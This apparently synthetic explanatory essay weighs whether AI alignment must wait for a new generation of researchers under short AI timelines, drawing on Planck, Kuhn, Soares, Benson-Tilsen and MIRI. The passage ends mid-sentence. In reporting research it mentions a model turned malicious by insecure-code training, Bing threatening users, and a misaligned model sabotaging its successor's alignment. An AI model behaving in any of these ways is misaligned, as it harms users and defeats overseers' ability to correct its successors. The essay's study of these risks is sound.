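# Generational turnover in research and short AI timelines

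## The argument and the terms it uses

Generational turnover in research is the replacement of scientists trained in one set of basic concepts by scientists trained in another. Historians and philosophers of science have long debated how much new ideas depend on it. The question has recently come up in AI alignment too, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Some alignment researchers think that the field still lacks the right basic concepts, and that most of the people who find or master them will have grown up with early versions of them. That could take decades, and many forecasters expect AI to change the world sooner.

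The argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives some markers, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it will probably run into severe disruption, so people would mostly want results before then.

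An AI timeline is an estimate of how long that will take, and the meaning of "short" has changed. Ord, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant ten to twenty years, while people with long timelines saw no sign that such AI would arrive within thirty. Now a short timeline means about five years, and roughly ten at most, while many people with long timelines say ten or twenty. A research programme that needs twenty-five years would once have suited people with long timelines, but it now runs past the central estimates of both camps.

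### Planck and Kuhn on how new ideas win

Planck's principle, the best-known remark about generations in science, holds that a new truth does not win by converting the people who oppose it, "but rather because its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" already knowing it. Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, drew this lesson in his autobiography. He recalled having a theoretical proof but being unable to make himself heard against the authority of Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach. *A Conservative Revolutionary*, a lecture on Planck, reproduces the passage.

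In Planck's German, which Today in Science History prints beside the English, the rising generation learns the truth *von vornherein*, from the outset, a detail the usual English translation omits. Planck made the same point in another passage, quoted by MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, where he wrote that Saul rarely becomes Paul and that the young get to know the ideas from the beginning. In both passages he was describing how a finished idea spreads, since he already had his result but lacked an audience.

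In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) quoted Planck and offered an explanation. In his account, a research community shares a "paradigm", a framework of basic concepts, questions and standards of proof. It starts from a concrete achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks* or Lavoisier's chemistry, that is impressive enough to draw followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Students learn the paradigm by working through its standard examples. Most then spend their careers solving problems within it, which Kuhn called normal science.

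Researchers in a field without a shared framework keep starting over. Kuhn's main example is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views as important experimenters. One group took attraction to be fundamental and explained repulsion as mechanical rebound. Another thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors, and some of its members tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did most to make his theory the shared one. Electricians could then stop rearguing the fundamentals and do more precise and specialised work. Alignment researchers have borrowed Kuhn's word for a field that has not yet reached this stage. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short glossary entry, applies it to alignment in general and to agent foundations, a theoretical branch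 of the field, because neither has an agreed set of concepts, theories and methods.

Kuhn argued that moving from one framework to another is hard because the two sides lack common ground for a proof. They disagree about which problems a theory has to solve, and they use the same words differently. For example, people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved took "earth" to mean, in part, something that stays put. Kuhn therefore thought the change of mind could not come one step at a time. He called it conversion and compared it to the moment when an ambiguous drawing flips from one figure to another. Copernicus's theory gained few converts for almost a century after his death, and scientists on the Continent took more than fifty years to accept Newton's.

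Kuhn supports Planck's principle less than his use of the quotation suggests, because he did not conclude that new theories win only when their opponents die. He wrote that a generation is "sometimes" necessary but most scientists can be reached one way or another, and few of Lavoisier's contemporaries needed more than a decade to see that his chemistry fitted the facts better than Joseph Priestley's.

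Kuhn also wrote that the people who invent frameworks have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". He reasoned that such people have little past practice tying them to the old rules, and so more easily notice that the rules have stopped working. In a footnote, he admitted that the idea was a cliché, that his support for it was impressionistic and that it badly needed systematic study. The best data he knew of, in Harvey Lehman's *Age and Achievement* (1953), did not separate fundamental rethinking from other kinds of contribution.

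### Accepting, mastering and creating a framework

The claim that a field needs new people to accept an idea is different from the claims that it needs them to master it or to create it. Citing Planck and Kuhn together makes the three easy to confuse.

Planck's principle is about how new ideas gain acceptance. Historians and economists have since tested it, with mixed results. It is probably the least important of the three for alignment. If a dozen researchers found a method that worked, resistance from senior colleagues might slow its adoption, but an AI company could use it without waiting for those colleagues to retire.

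In a postscript added in 1969, Kuhn discussed mastery of a new theory and distinguished being persuaded of it from being converted to it. Some physicists who met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age came to believe the new theory fully but still could not think in its terms. Such a person can use the theory, but only "as a foreigner in a foreign environment", and his work depends on others who do think in its terms. A field could therefore agree unanimously on a new framework and have hardly anyone able to extend it.

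Kuhn's remark about the young and the new concerns the creation of new ideas. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, takes a more extreme view of how hard this is. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, he argues that the central technical problem of alignment is so difficult that raising human intelligence would be a better use of resources than working on it directly. On that view, young researchers and newcomers may not be enough, and the field needs more intelligent people.

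The alignment argument relies on mastery and creation together. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment theory nonprofit, wrote that in the worst case a field has to raise a new generation on a half-finished framework. Only those people, he argued, will know the technical material well enough to see what is still confused and be young enough to find another way of looking at it. He quotes Planck in support, but Planck was complaining about how others received a result that one man already had. Opponents can take a lifetime to accept a theory that one person found in a few years, so slow acceptance is not evidence that the discovery was slow.

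"Generation" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a lifespan, a career or a training cohort. In Planck's version, opponents have to die, which may take forty or fifty years from the height of their influence. If they only have to retire and give up their posts and their say over funding, the relevant unit is a career, and the wait is somewhat shorter. A training cohort, the students who enter a field together and learn to do research, takes much less time, usually four to six years of doctoral study.

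Short timelines are too short for a lifespan or a career, but they leave room for one cohort of researchers and perhaps two. One cohort is enough to master a set of concepts, provided the concepts already exist to be taught. Creating new concepts may not require even a new cohort, because someone "very new" to a field, in Kuhn's wording, can be fifty years old. An argument that alignment will take decades therefore has to rest on the time it takes to find the right concepts, and on the possibility that several cohorts must follow one another before anyone does, rather than on waiting for researchers to die.

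### The argument in numbered premises

With those distinctions made, the argument runs as follows.

1. Aligning very capable AI needs a new framework, which nobody has yet.
2. The people who find or master such a framework are mainly people trained from the start in it, or in a rough early version of it.
3. Finding the framework, training those people and waiting for their results takes decades.
4. Transformative AI may come sooner, perhaps within ten years.
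5. So the work will not be finished in time.

The conclusion is too strong. Premise 4 contains only a "may", so it follows only that the work may come too late. How likely that is depends on how many years the work needs and how many remain until transformative AI, both of which are uncertain. Someone who is sure that the work needs twenty-five years, and gives a one-in-four chance that transformative AI takes longer than that, should see a three-in-four chance that the work comes too late, but might still think it worth starting. Benson-Tilsen reasons in much this way in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He says flatly that nobody will solve alignment well enough if such AI arrives within five years, but he still wants most people working on the problem to be open to ideas that would help only in twenty.

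Critics can reject any step of the argument. Those who expect improved versions of today's methods to be enough deny premise 1. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), for example, treats alignment as a quantity of work, measured in person-years. It judges alignment harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme, with perhaps 10 to 20% of the work done. It also concludes that the field is not on track to finish before superintelligence arrives, so someone can reject premise 1 and still reach a conclusion similar to the argument's.

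Premise 2 fails if established scientists can adopt and extend new frameworks about as well as their students can, or if AI systems can do the conceptual work themselves. The historical evidence on age and new ideas is relevant mainly to the first possibility.

Three practical proposals challenge premise 3: faster training, early-career funding and recruitment from other fields. All are forms of compression, meaning measures intended to shorten the wait. Recruitment also challenges premise 2. A physicist who moves into alignment at forty has not trained in its concepts from the start, so she is less likely to master the framework. But she is very new to the field, which on Kuhn's account makes her more likely to invent one.

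Premise 4 depends on forecasting and policy, since governments or companies could slow AI development. A commenter on Soares's note questions the deadline, suggesting that researchers might develop a less rigorous craft of alignment that is good enough for AI of roughly human ability, then use those systems to help align more capable ones. As long as the craft stayed ahead of the systems' capabilities, a full theory could arrive after the first transformative AI and still be in time. The commenter thinks this would probably require coordination so that nobody builds AI more powerful than people know how to align.

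### The four stages of the lead time

The lead time is the number of years from now until people trained in a new framework have produced usable results. It has four stages: finding the framework, preparing texts and teachers, training people, and producing the results.

The time needed to find a framework is the hardest to predict. Lavoisier deposited a sealed note on his new chemistry less than a year after the first thorough study of the weight problem in the old chemistry. Copernicus and Einstein came long after astronomers and physicists first noticed that something was wrong. Sometimes the search fails. In *The Response to Crisis*, a chapter of the same book, Kuhn describes scientists giving up on a problem and leaving it for "a future generation with more developed tools".

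Texts and teachers come next. Kuhn observes in that chapter that students accept theories on the authority of the teacher and the textbook because they have neither the alternatives nor the competence to do otherwise, so someone has to turn the founders' papers and conversations into something a beginner can follow. Ord, in his Forethought essay, allows about five years for a book to go from first plan to real impact. He means books for a wide readership, and a textbook for a subject whose terms are still shifting could well take longer.

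Training then takes at least the length of a cohort. Students have to learn the concepts and acquire research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and judge which results matter. The productive work begins in earnest only after that, and it looks much like Kuhn's normal science, in which many people solve well-posed problems with shared tools.

These stages largely follow one another because each needs something from the one before it. Researchers must find concepts before anyone can write a textbook about them, and students cannot train in a framework until someone can teach it. The stages overlap somewhat, since founders take on apprentices before any textbook exists and doctoral students publish before they graduate, but the lead time is still close to the sum of the four stages' lengths.

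Adding people shortens the research by less than one might hope because the search for a framework, unlike productive work, is hard to divide. A reader of Soares's note objected that engineering projects often go faster with more people, as they did in wartime. The reply was that this holds once somebody has worked out how to do the thing at all. More searchers raise the odds that one of them starts early on the right approach, but that approach still takes as long to work through. Benson-Tilsen writes that sequential progress "can barely be sped up with more bodies".

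Suppose, as an invented example, that the four stages take 10, 4, 5 and 6 years, for a total of 25. If doubling the number of researchers halved the last stage and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 22 years. Even with unlimited researchers, it would still be 19. If the first framework were fundamentally wrong and the students trained in it had to replace it, the first three stages would have to be repeated, and the total would rise to 44 years.

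## The case that alignment needs decades of new thinking

Benson-Tilsen gives the fullest defence of the idea that nobody can hurry the search for a framework. He starts from the ideas needed to build AI rather than those needed to align it. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he asks when people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that changes the world the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out. He thinks this probably takes a set of significant ideas about intelligence, such as universal computation, probability distributions and gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small corrections. Few people can produce ideas like these, and many of the ideas depend on earlier ones, so they have to come in order.

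Carl Shulman argues that AGI is unusually likely in the near future because companies have been adding computing power about four times as fast as for most of the history of AI. Benson-Tilsen replies that this reasoning works if every necessary input is growing that fast, but he thinks original thought about intelligence is not, since many of the new researchers think alike and many spend their time scaling up or varying what already exists.

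He put the point more strongly in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. He wrote that the ideas that matter are "the sort of thing that you usually get 0 of in your life", though a lucky thinker gets one and an epochal genius gets several. He thought ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many, because each takes deep familiarity with a problem and a long struggle. He says he bases this on the history of ideas, but he doesn't discuss any cases in the dialogue.

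In 2023, Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving within ten to fifteen years and a further 40 to 45% over the next 45 or so, with a median of about 2075. He called these numbers little better than guesses. He suggested that anyone who wanted a proper model start with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of random events to happen one after another. Suppose, in an invented example, that a field needs four insights and waits an average of eight years for each. The expected total is 32 years, with about a 4% chance of getting all four within ten. If the average wait falls to four years, the expected total falls to 16 and the ten-year chance rises to about 24%. Nobody knows how many insights are missing, so Benson-Tilsen would mix distributions for different numbers of them.

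He would also adjust the model for how many people are doing original research. Extra original thinkers would then speed up sequential progress, so his earlier remark that extra bodies can barely do so applies to people working on variations of old ideas.

### Research that takes serial years

Soares makes a similar argument about alignment itself, in the same note as his claim about raising a generation on a half-finished framework. He imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research, of which 900 split into separate five-year pieces that 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each. Different people can work on the four at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them sooner. The project therefore takes 25 years whether the field has 200 researchers or 20,000.

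Soares was arguing against people who defend their work on making AI more capable by saying that it helps alignment even more. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that completes all 900 divisible person-years of alignment work but brings AGI two years closer makes success impossible.

In his view, the work that many people can share includes observing how AI systems behave and perhaps, one day, studying how an artificial mind thinks. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds takes years of work that must be done in sequence. If alignment needs three rounds in which a new generation learns flawed concepts and then replaces them, even 25 years seems fast to him. That would be about eight years a round, less than the time it takes to do two doctorates in a row. He says he sees this pattern in the development of mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics, but he doesn't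 work through any of these examples. The 25 years is also an input to his model, not a result.

The two kinds of research are also less cleanly separated than in the model. One reader of the note pointed out that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has its own steps that must come in order. Some of those steps may require a fairly capable AI model to study, since researchers can make sense of parts of large image-recognition networks that have no readable counterpart in very small ones. A more capable AI model could then save some serial years as well as use some up.

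Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky think existing AI models could keep researchers busy for decades. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, from the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot once threatened its users. They also think the current way of building AI is a dead end for alignment, so they would expect decades of study to teach people more about how intelligence works but not to make that approach viable.

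### Neglected questions and inherited assumptions

The alignment field gains researchers every year, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it is failing to produce the concepts it needs, partly because hardly anyone is looking for them. In his advice to people who want to work on the core of the problem, and in his replies to readers, he says the field has barely touched basic questions such as what values are. To make an AI keep certain values as it learns, researchers presumably have to know what inside the system would count as a value. He grants that people discuss this, but he thinks they mostly ask the wrong version of the question, and never on a serious scale.

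He says that leading alignment research hardly counts as alignment research. He still sees value in some of it because it makes the risks easier for outsiders to see, which could help slow AI down. He thinks that may be worth more than real alignment research. But his standard for real alignment research presupposes that the field needs a new framework, so people who expect today's methods to improve enough have no reason to accept that standard.

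The questions stay neglected partly because they are hard to explain. A researcher who works on them will find fewer grants, jobs, mentors and collaborators. The questions also take up most of a person's attention. Benson-Tilsen estimates that he can pursue about 0.7 of a serious inquiry at a time.

The rest of his answer is about deference. Everyone who enters a field has to take most of its beliefs on trust. The damage comes from background beliefs that shape what people investigate, because people can go for years without examining them and by then have built a research career on them. Being contrarian does not solve this problem. He complains that newcomers often pick the easiest assumption to question, such as whose values an AI should be aligned to, and so avoid hearing what earlier researchers learned. He would rather they invented complete designs for a safe AI and worked out why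 each must fail, and did this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would.

He has suggested to about ten people that they take an ordinary job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. He isn't sure this has worked for anyone, except perhaps himself and a few others who ended up at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He guesses that people absorb the opinions held where they work, which is one reason he would instead pay newcomers to investigate freely for years.

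### What holders of this view want done

MIRI spent most of its first two decades on alignment research and now campaigns to stop AI development. Its staff write in *The Problem* that they could easily see alignment taking "multiple generations of researchers", and that the world is extremely unlikely to have that much time. They do not expect a well-funded crash programme to help, because its leaders would already need the expertise to recognise the few people who can tell a workable proposal from a lethal one, among many others with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. The leaders would also have to be willing to reject every proposal if all of them were bad.

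MIRI's *Research* says the organisation changed strategy in 2024 because alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone too slowly and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Such research is now a fairly small part of its work. By its own account, MIRI worked mainly on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018 and tried more engineering-heavy approaches from 2017. By 2020 its leaders doubted that any of this would produce results soon enough. This record shows that one small organisation did not solve the problem quickly, but it can't show whether MIRI needed more time or a different approach.

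MIRI wants a halt that lasts until researchers know how to align superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. Governments would first need what MIRI calls an off switch, which involves tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. MIRI was still campaigning in autumn 2026, after some AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown across the industry.

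If nobody can speed up alignment research, the only way to give it more time is to delay AI. This argument supports a long halt much better than a short pause. If alignment takes 25 years and transformative AI is ten years away, a five-year pause would still leave alignment ten years late. Since both numbers are uncertain, a short pause would improve the odds a little. MIRI also has a reason for a halt that doesn't depend on generational turnover. It thinks developers will have to get superintelligence right on the first critical try. Even if alignment took only a few years, developers should delay if they were about to make that try unprepared.

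Benson-Tilsen also wants a moratorium on research that makes AI more capable. His more unusual proposal is to develop a kind of empathy deep enough that someone could tell an AI developer that succeeding would kill everyone, and have the developer really hear it. He wants more people to take up projects that may not produce results for twenty years or more, which he thinks funders neglect.

His other main hope is to produce more exceptional thinkers by enhancing human intelligence. If enhanced people could solve alignment and nobody else could do it in time, he reasons, getting them a year sooner would be almost as good as getting AGI a year later. But enhancement would also take a long time. A reader of Soares's note guessed that highly enhanced adults were possible in about 30 years, and implied that extra effort could not shorten the wait. That is soon enough if AGI arrives around 2075,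 but if it arrives within ten years, enhancement depends on a halt as much as alignment research does.

### New people or more time

This argument mostly supports giving researchers more time, and only weakly supports the claim that they have to be new researchers. In Soares's toy model, one researcher could complete a 25-year piece between the ages of thirty and fifty-five. Researchers would need to be replaced only if his added remark about youth and half-finished frameworks holds, and he offers that as the worst case.

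Benson-Tilsen's account of how insights happen arguably favours people already in the field. If an important idea requires deep context and a long struggle, someone who has spent fifteen years on the problem has a head start over a student. His argument about deference favours the student, since the experienced researcher also has fifteen years of unexamined assumptions. But students pick up the same assumptions from their teachers and employers, and people of any age could try to acquire the habit of doubt he proposes as a remedy.

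His writing contains one better argument for new people. If even very able thinkers get only one important idea in a lifetime, and alignment needs several, then several such thinkers have to work on it. Some may already be in the field. If there are too few, the field has to find more, and they could as easily be mathematics professors as students. His view is therefore a fairly good case for more calendar time and more exceptional people, but a weak one for waiting until a new generation grows up.

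### Demski's replies

Demski disagreed mainly about AI capabilities. When the dialogue began, he put the chance of superintelligence by about 2030 at 50 or 60%, though he admitted that his estimate tended to follow the views of whoever he had spoken to last. His median was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen and single-digit years away after he talked to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

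Someone at their live debate compared fixing the flaws of language models to whack-a-mole, in which new problems keep appearing because nobody understands what causes them. Demski replied that people who make AI more capable can keep playing that game because they can try again after every failure, but people working on safety lose the first time they miss a problem in a superintelligent system. He also noted that safety ideas are harder to evaluate than ideas for improving capabilities, which can simply be tried. These differences explain how AI could arrive quickly while alignment stays slow. They strengthen the argument that alignment needs decades of new thinking, but weaken Benson-Tilsen's case for a late AGI.

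Demski also doubted that progress in AI needs once-a-century insights. Important ideas are rarer in some fields than in others, and a programmer can often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster through a series of small improvements. Benson-Tilsen replied that if carriages went from one horse to two, then four, then eight, nobody should conclude that a team of horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented new technologies.

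The reply most relevant to generations comes from Demski, who thinks AI research has suffered from a huge gap between having ideas and implementing them. A professor who designs cognitive architectures (blueprints for a whole mind) may need several generations of graduate students, working over thirty years, to build what he or she has in mind. If AI cut those thirty years to a few weeks, researchers could try every untested idea and learn from the results much sooner. Some of the decades attributed to a lack of insight may have been spent waiting for students to write code. Benson-Tilsen had already accepted that automation could speed up the relevant research, but he doubted it would more than double the pace. He also gave the AI companies' current work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030, because he thought they were working on the wrong things.

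By the end of the dialogue, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30% by 2030. He still expected the yearly chance to drop sharply after that, because spending on computing power cannot keep growing at its present rate. Neither man's conclusion about policy depended on the number. In his last line, Demski called for all AGI research to stop.

### The predictions and the results of 2026

In 2025, both men agreed that language models did badly on novel problems. Demski reported that when he asked one to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic error, such as assuming the conclusion. That description soon went out of date. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that in February 2026, models solved more than half of ten research-level problems that mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to be in training data, and likened this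 to finishing graduate school. Demski had expected models to resemble a smart doctoral student by 2027, so his forecast has held up well.

Benson-Tilsen had predicted that in the next few years language models probably would not come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians found as interesting as their own, do insightful science by themselves, or match current models after training on 300 times less data. He had also said that AI would do very impressive things on "highly algebraic" problems, meaning those that can be solved by manipulating concepts people already have. An AI could therefore solve an open problem without refuting his prediction about concepts, and the mathematical results don't measure how much data a model needs.

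Benson-Tilsen's prediction about insightful science is more doubtful. In 2026, the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as calling it "highly unlikely" that brute force would have located the counterexample. Benson-Tilsen could answer that even this needed no new concepts, but Demski had already warned him about redefining creativity as whatever AI cannot do yet. Benson-Tilsen argues that people often make sound judgements, such as those about a defendant's intent, that they could not turn into the terms of a bet. That is true, but it leaves his claim hard to test.

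METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a more mixed picture of the pace in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). By August, public discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply, and public discovery of mathematical results had sped up somewhat. Optimisation, the search for more efficient solutions, had not sped up dramatically. AI companies may also have made unpublished discoveries.

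All this counts more against Benson-Tilsen's late date for AGI than against his claim that alignment research is slow. Mathematicians can check a proof or a counterexample, and developers can train AI on problems whose answers they can check, but nobody has a comparable test for an account of what values are.

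## The case that no new human generation is needed

People who doubt that alignment has to wait for a new generation of researchers give two reasons. Some argue that the field does not need a new framework, because developers can find and correct each AI model's faults before building the next. Others allow that it may need new concepts but expect AI systems to produce them. These views rest on different evidence, but a person can hold both, since AI could also do much of the correcting.

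### Learning from failed models

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on AI safety at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a Transformer article on the field's new optimism, he says he thinks current methods will be enough. He compares AI developers to bridge builders, who study a collapsed bridge and build the next one better.

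The comparison works only if people survive the failures. MIRI thinks they would not survive a failure with superintelligence, which is why it talks about a first critical try. Garriga-Alonso replies that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A new model takes enormous capital to build and improves fairly slowly during training, and so far each has been only somewhat better than the last. He expects AI to take 5 to 20 years to pass through the human range of intelligence, rather than the minutes that some earlier theorists feared.

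Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Researchers deliberately build faulty models, called model organisms after the fruit flies used in biology labs, to learn how easily a fault arises and which corrections remove it.

The cycle from discovering a problem to explaining and fixing it can take just four months, a small fraction of the length of a doctorate. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code also made it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. *How hard a problem is alignment* recounts that by June, several teams had worked out why. The training had made the model adopt a villainous character it had learned from human writing, and the teams could detect that character inside the model and reverse the change.

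A more basic problem, teaching an AI human values, became easier because the technology changed. In 2019, leading AI researchers were debating whether an AI could learn human values at all, since the most impressive systems then learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Developers now start by training a model on vast amounts of human text, which teaches it a great deal about human values. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that a passable description of those values would take very roughly a gigabyte. Nobody could write that by hand as a scoring rule, but a language model can learn it easily. The paper adds that the danger was always that an AI would understand what people want and not care. Benson-Tilsen's question about what inside a system would count as a value therefore remains open.

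Garriga-Alonso describes the plan for aligning more capable models as a kind of induction. A well-aligned model can help people align the next one, which will be less capable than its overseer for most of its training. Developers can therefore give the new model good values early and try to preserve them. He thinks the first step is already in place, because he considers Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus well aligned.

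Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees that current models are quite well aligned and calls this the main hope. But he worries that a misaligned model used to design its successor could sabotage the work by aligning the successor to its own goals. It would not need to take over the world itself, because the more capable successor could do that. He also reports that Anthropic still relies heavily on people to catch alignment problems, so models have not yet aligned their successors without human help.

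The two also disagreed about whether each step will be as small as the last. Hubinger argued that AI capability grows exponentially, so the gap between a model and its overseer keeps widening. Another participant, who had worked on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, replied that this depends on the units. The length of task that an AI can complete has grown exponentially, but the logarithm of that length has grown linearly, as has the Epoch index. Hubinger was not persuaded, partly because the work of overseeing a more intelligent system may not divide into smaller tasks. Neither had a measure of the relevant gap, which is how hard it is for one model to catch another's mistakes.

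Optimism has nevertheless spread. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. Leike is more cautious, and says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks many methods start to break down once models are far more capable than people. All the successes so far come from models whose faults people could recognise, so they are good evidence that iteration works up to about human level but much weaker evidence that it works beyond that.

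### Alignment in person-years

*How hard a problem is alignment* tries to quantify how much of this work remains. It starts from a scale drawn by Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The paper uses language models' rough estimates of the effort that went into each, and of the effort already spent on alignment.

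| Project | What the estimate covers | Person-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam engine safety | People working mainly on safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo | Rocketry from the rocket equation to the end of the programme, without the separate Soviet effort | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP | Work up to early 2026 | 3,000–6,000 |
| Alignment | Safety and alignment work from 2001 to early 2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

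The range for alignment is wide because the language models gave different estimates of how many part-time and academic researchers to add to the published headcounts. The author kept the lowest and highest figures and used about 10,000 as the middle estimate.

He then asked how far the other projects had got after the same amount of work. Steam engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and physicists had the first two laws of thermodynamics, but most of the detailed work remained. It reached 10,000 in the 1880s, when it was close to done. Rocketry reached 10,000 around 1950, when American engineers had test-fired most of their captured German V-2s and a crewed moon landing looked decades away at best. He judged alignment to be less advanced than steam engine safety at the same point, but more advanced than rocketry. Based on that and a long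 review of recent progress, he guessed that about 10% of the work was done, or perhaps 20% excluding the routine part that AI could take over.

He says the 10% is a gut feeling. Combined with his middle estimate of the work so far, it implies a total of about 100,000 person-years, which is several times the effort spent on steam engine safety and a small fraction of that spent on Apollo. At the extremes, the same method gives totals from 18,000 to 270,000.

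The field has been growing by about 20% a year. If that growth has been steady, all the work to date equals about five and a half years of work at the present rate. Five more years of such growth would multiply the total by about 2.5, taking alignment from 10% done to 25%, or from 20% to 50%. If growth rose to 50% a year, the total would quadruple in five years, to 40% or 80%. His calculations imply that the work would finish in about nine to thirteen years at the present growth rate and about six to seven and a half at the faster one. He therefore wants the field to grow at more than double its current rate and, if possible, to have extra time.

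In these sums, a larger field can finish sooner, but in Soares's toy model, a 25-year piece of serial research takes 25 years however many people join. Counting person-years treats ten people working for one year as equal to one person working for ten. That is reasonable for inspecting boilers or testing models, but less so for finding a missing concept. A field could be 90% done by this count and still be decades from finishing if the last 10% were one of these serial pieces.

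The author guesses that solving P versus NP might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, about the same range as steam engine safety and far less than Apollo. Yet Olah placed it above Apollo on his scale. The author thinks this is because few people are qualified to work on it and money would not produce many more. He concludes that beyond Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem depends on a change of framework. He accepts that if alignment is that kind of problem, much of the work so far may have been wasted, or at best a broad preliminary exploration.

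Most industries make things safe enough by adding precautions and patching holes. He expects alignment to resemble air safety more than cryptography, where one hard discovery can settle a question. He also doubts that controlling a superintelligence requires a trick too clever for it to understand. He understands how hormones such as oxytocin make him care for his family and does not want to escape their influence, so he thinks simple, transparent motives might also work on a far more intelligent mind. He admits that there is a dangerous gap between that hunch and a tested method.

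The steam engine supports his argument less than it seems to. Making it safe took a new branch of physics, and he points out that inventing thermodynamics was not the time-consuming part. That is true in person-years, since he counts only a few dozen scientists. But a small share of the person-years can take a large share of the calendar time, and people had been building steam engines for about 150 years before physicists had the first two laws of thermodynamics.

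His better reply is that alignment may already have much of its framework. One candidate is simulator theory, proposed in 2022. It treats a language model as something that can play many characters, so aligning the model means controlling which character appears. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have also developed shared ideas about how a network stores concepts. He thinks simulator theory would predict the discovery about insecure code, although the researchers who made the discovery called it surprising. A prediction published in advance would have been stronger evidence. Still, if he is right, the field found a usable framework in a few years, mostly with people already working in it, and the remaining work looks more like Kuhn's normal science.

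### AI systems as the new researchers

Even if alignment needs further concepts, new people may not be the ones to find them. Some alignment researchers use "alignment MVP", after the software industry's "minimum viable product", to mean an AI that does alignment research safely and well, and at enough speed and scale to make human efforts obsolete. An argument made in 2026 concerns what such a system would mean for people thinking of entering the field, assuming one is possible.

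If AI timelines are short enough, training new researchers becomes less valuable, even though current research remains worthwhile. Suppose a student needs five years of training. The student will contribute for two years if AI takes over the work in year seven, but never if it takes over in year four.

People and AI systems would probably work side by side for a while, perhaps for weeks or years. Somebody would also have to direct the systems, but these jobs would be few and should probably not go to beginners. Most of the remaining human work would be to make sure that AI companies build the system, have it solve alignment, and apply the solution before they build something they can't shut down.

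Short timelines are the reason that decades of training look too slow, but the same progress might produce AI systems that can do the research without decades of training. This would help only if AI became good at conceptual alignment work before it became dangerous, and if people had good grounds to trust it at that point. Some researchers once expected that any AI able to do science would already be able to take over the world. They were wrong, which makes it more plausible that AI could help with alignment before it becomes dangerous, though solving alignment is much harder than ordinary scientific work.

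The argument assumes that a safe and effective AI researcher is possible. If it isn't, people will have to keep doing the research, and new researchers are still worth training. Someone unsure about this assumption should place less value on training, but still some.

### What AI contributed to research in 2026

AI's most famous results of the year are in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer among larger numbers at a rate that a smooth formula describes well. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the formula's errors to the points where a certain function equals zero, and conjectured that all the important points lie on a single line. The conjecture implies that the formula's errors are about as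 small as possible.

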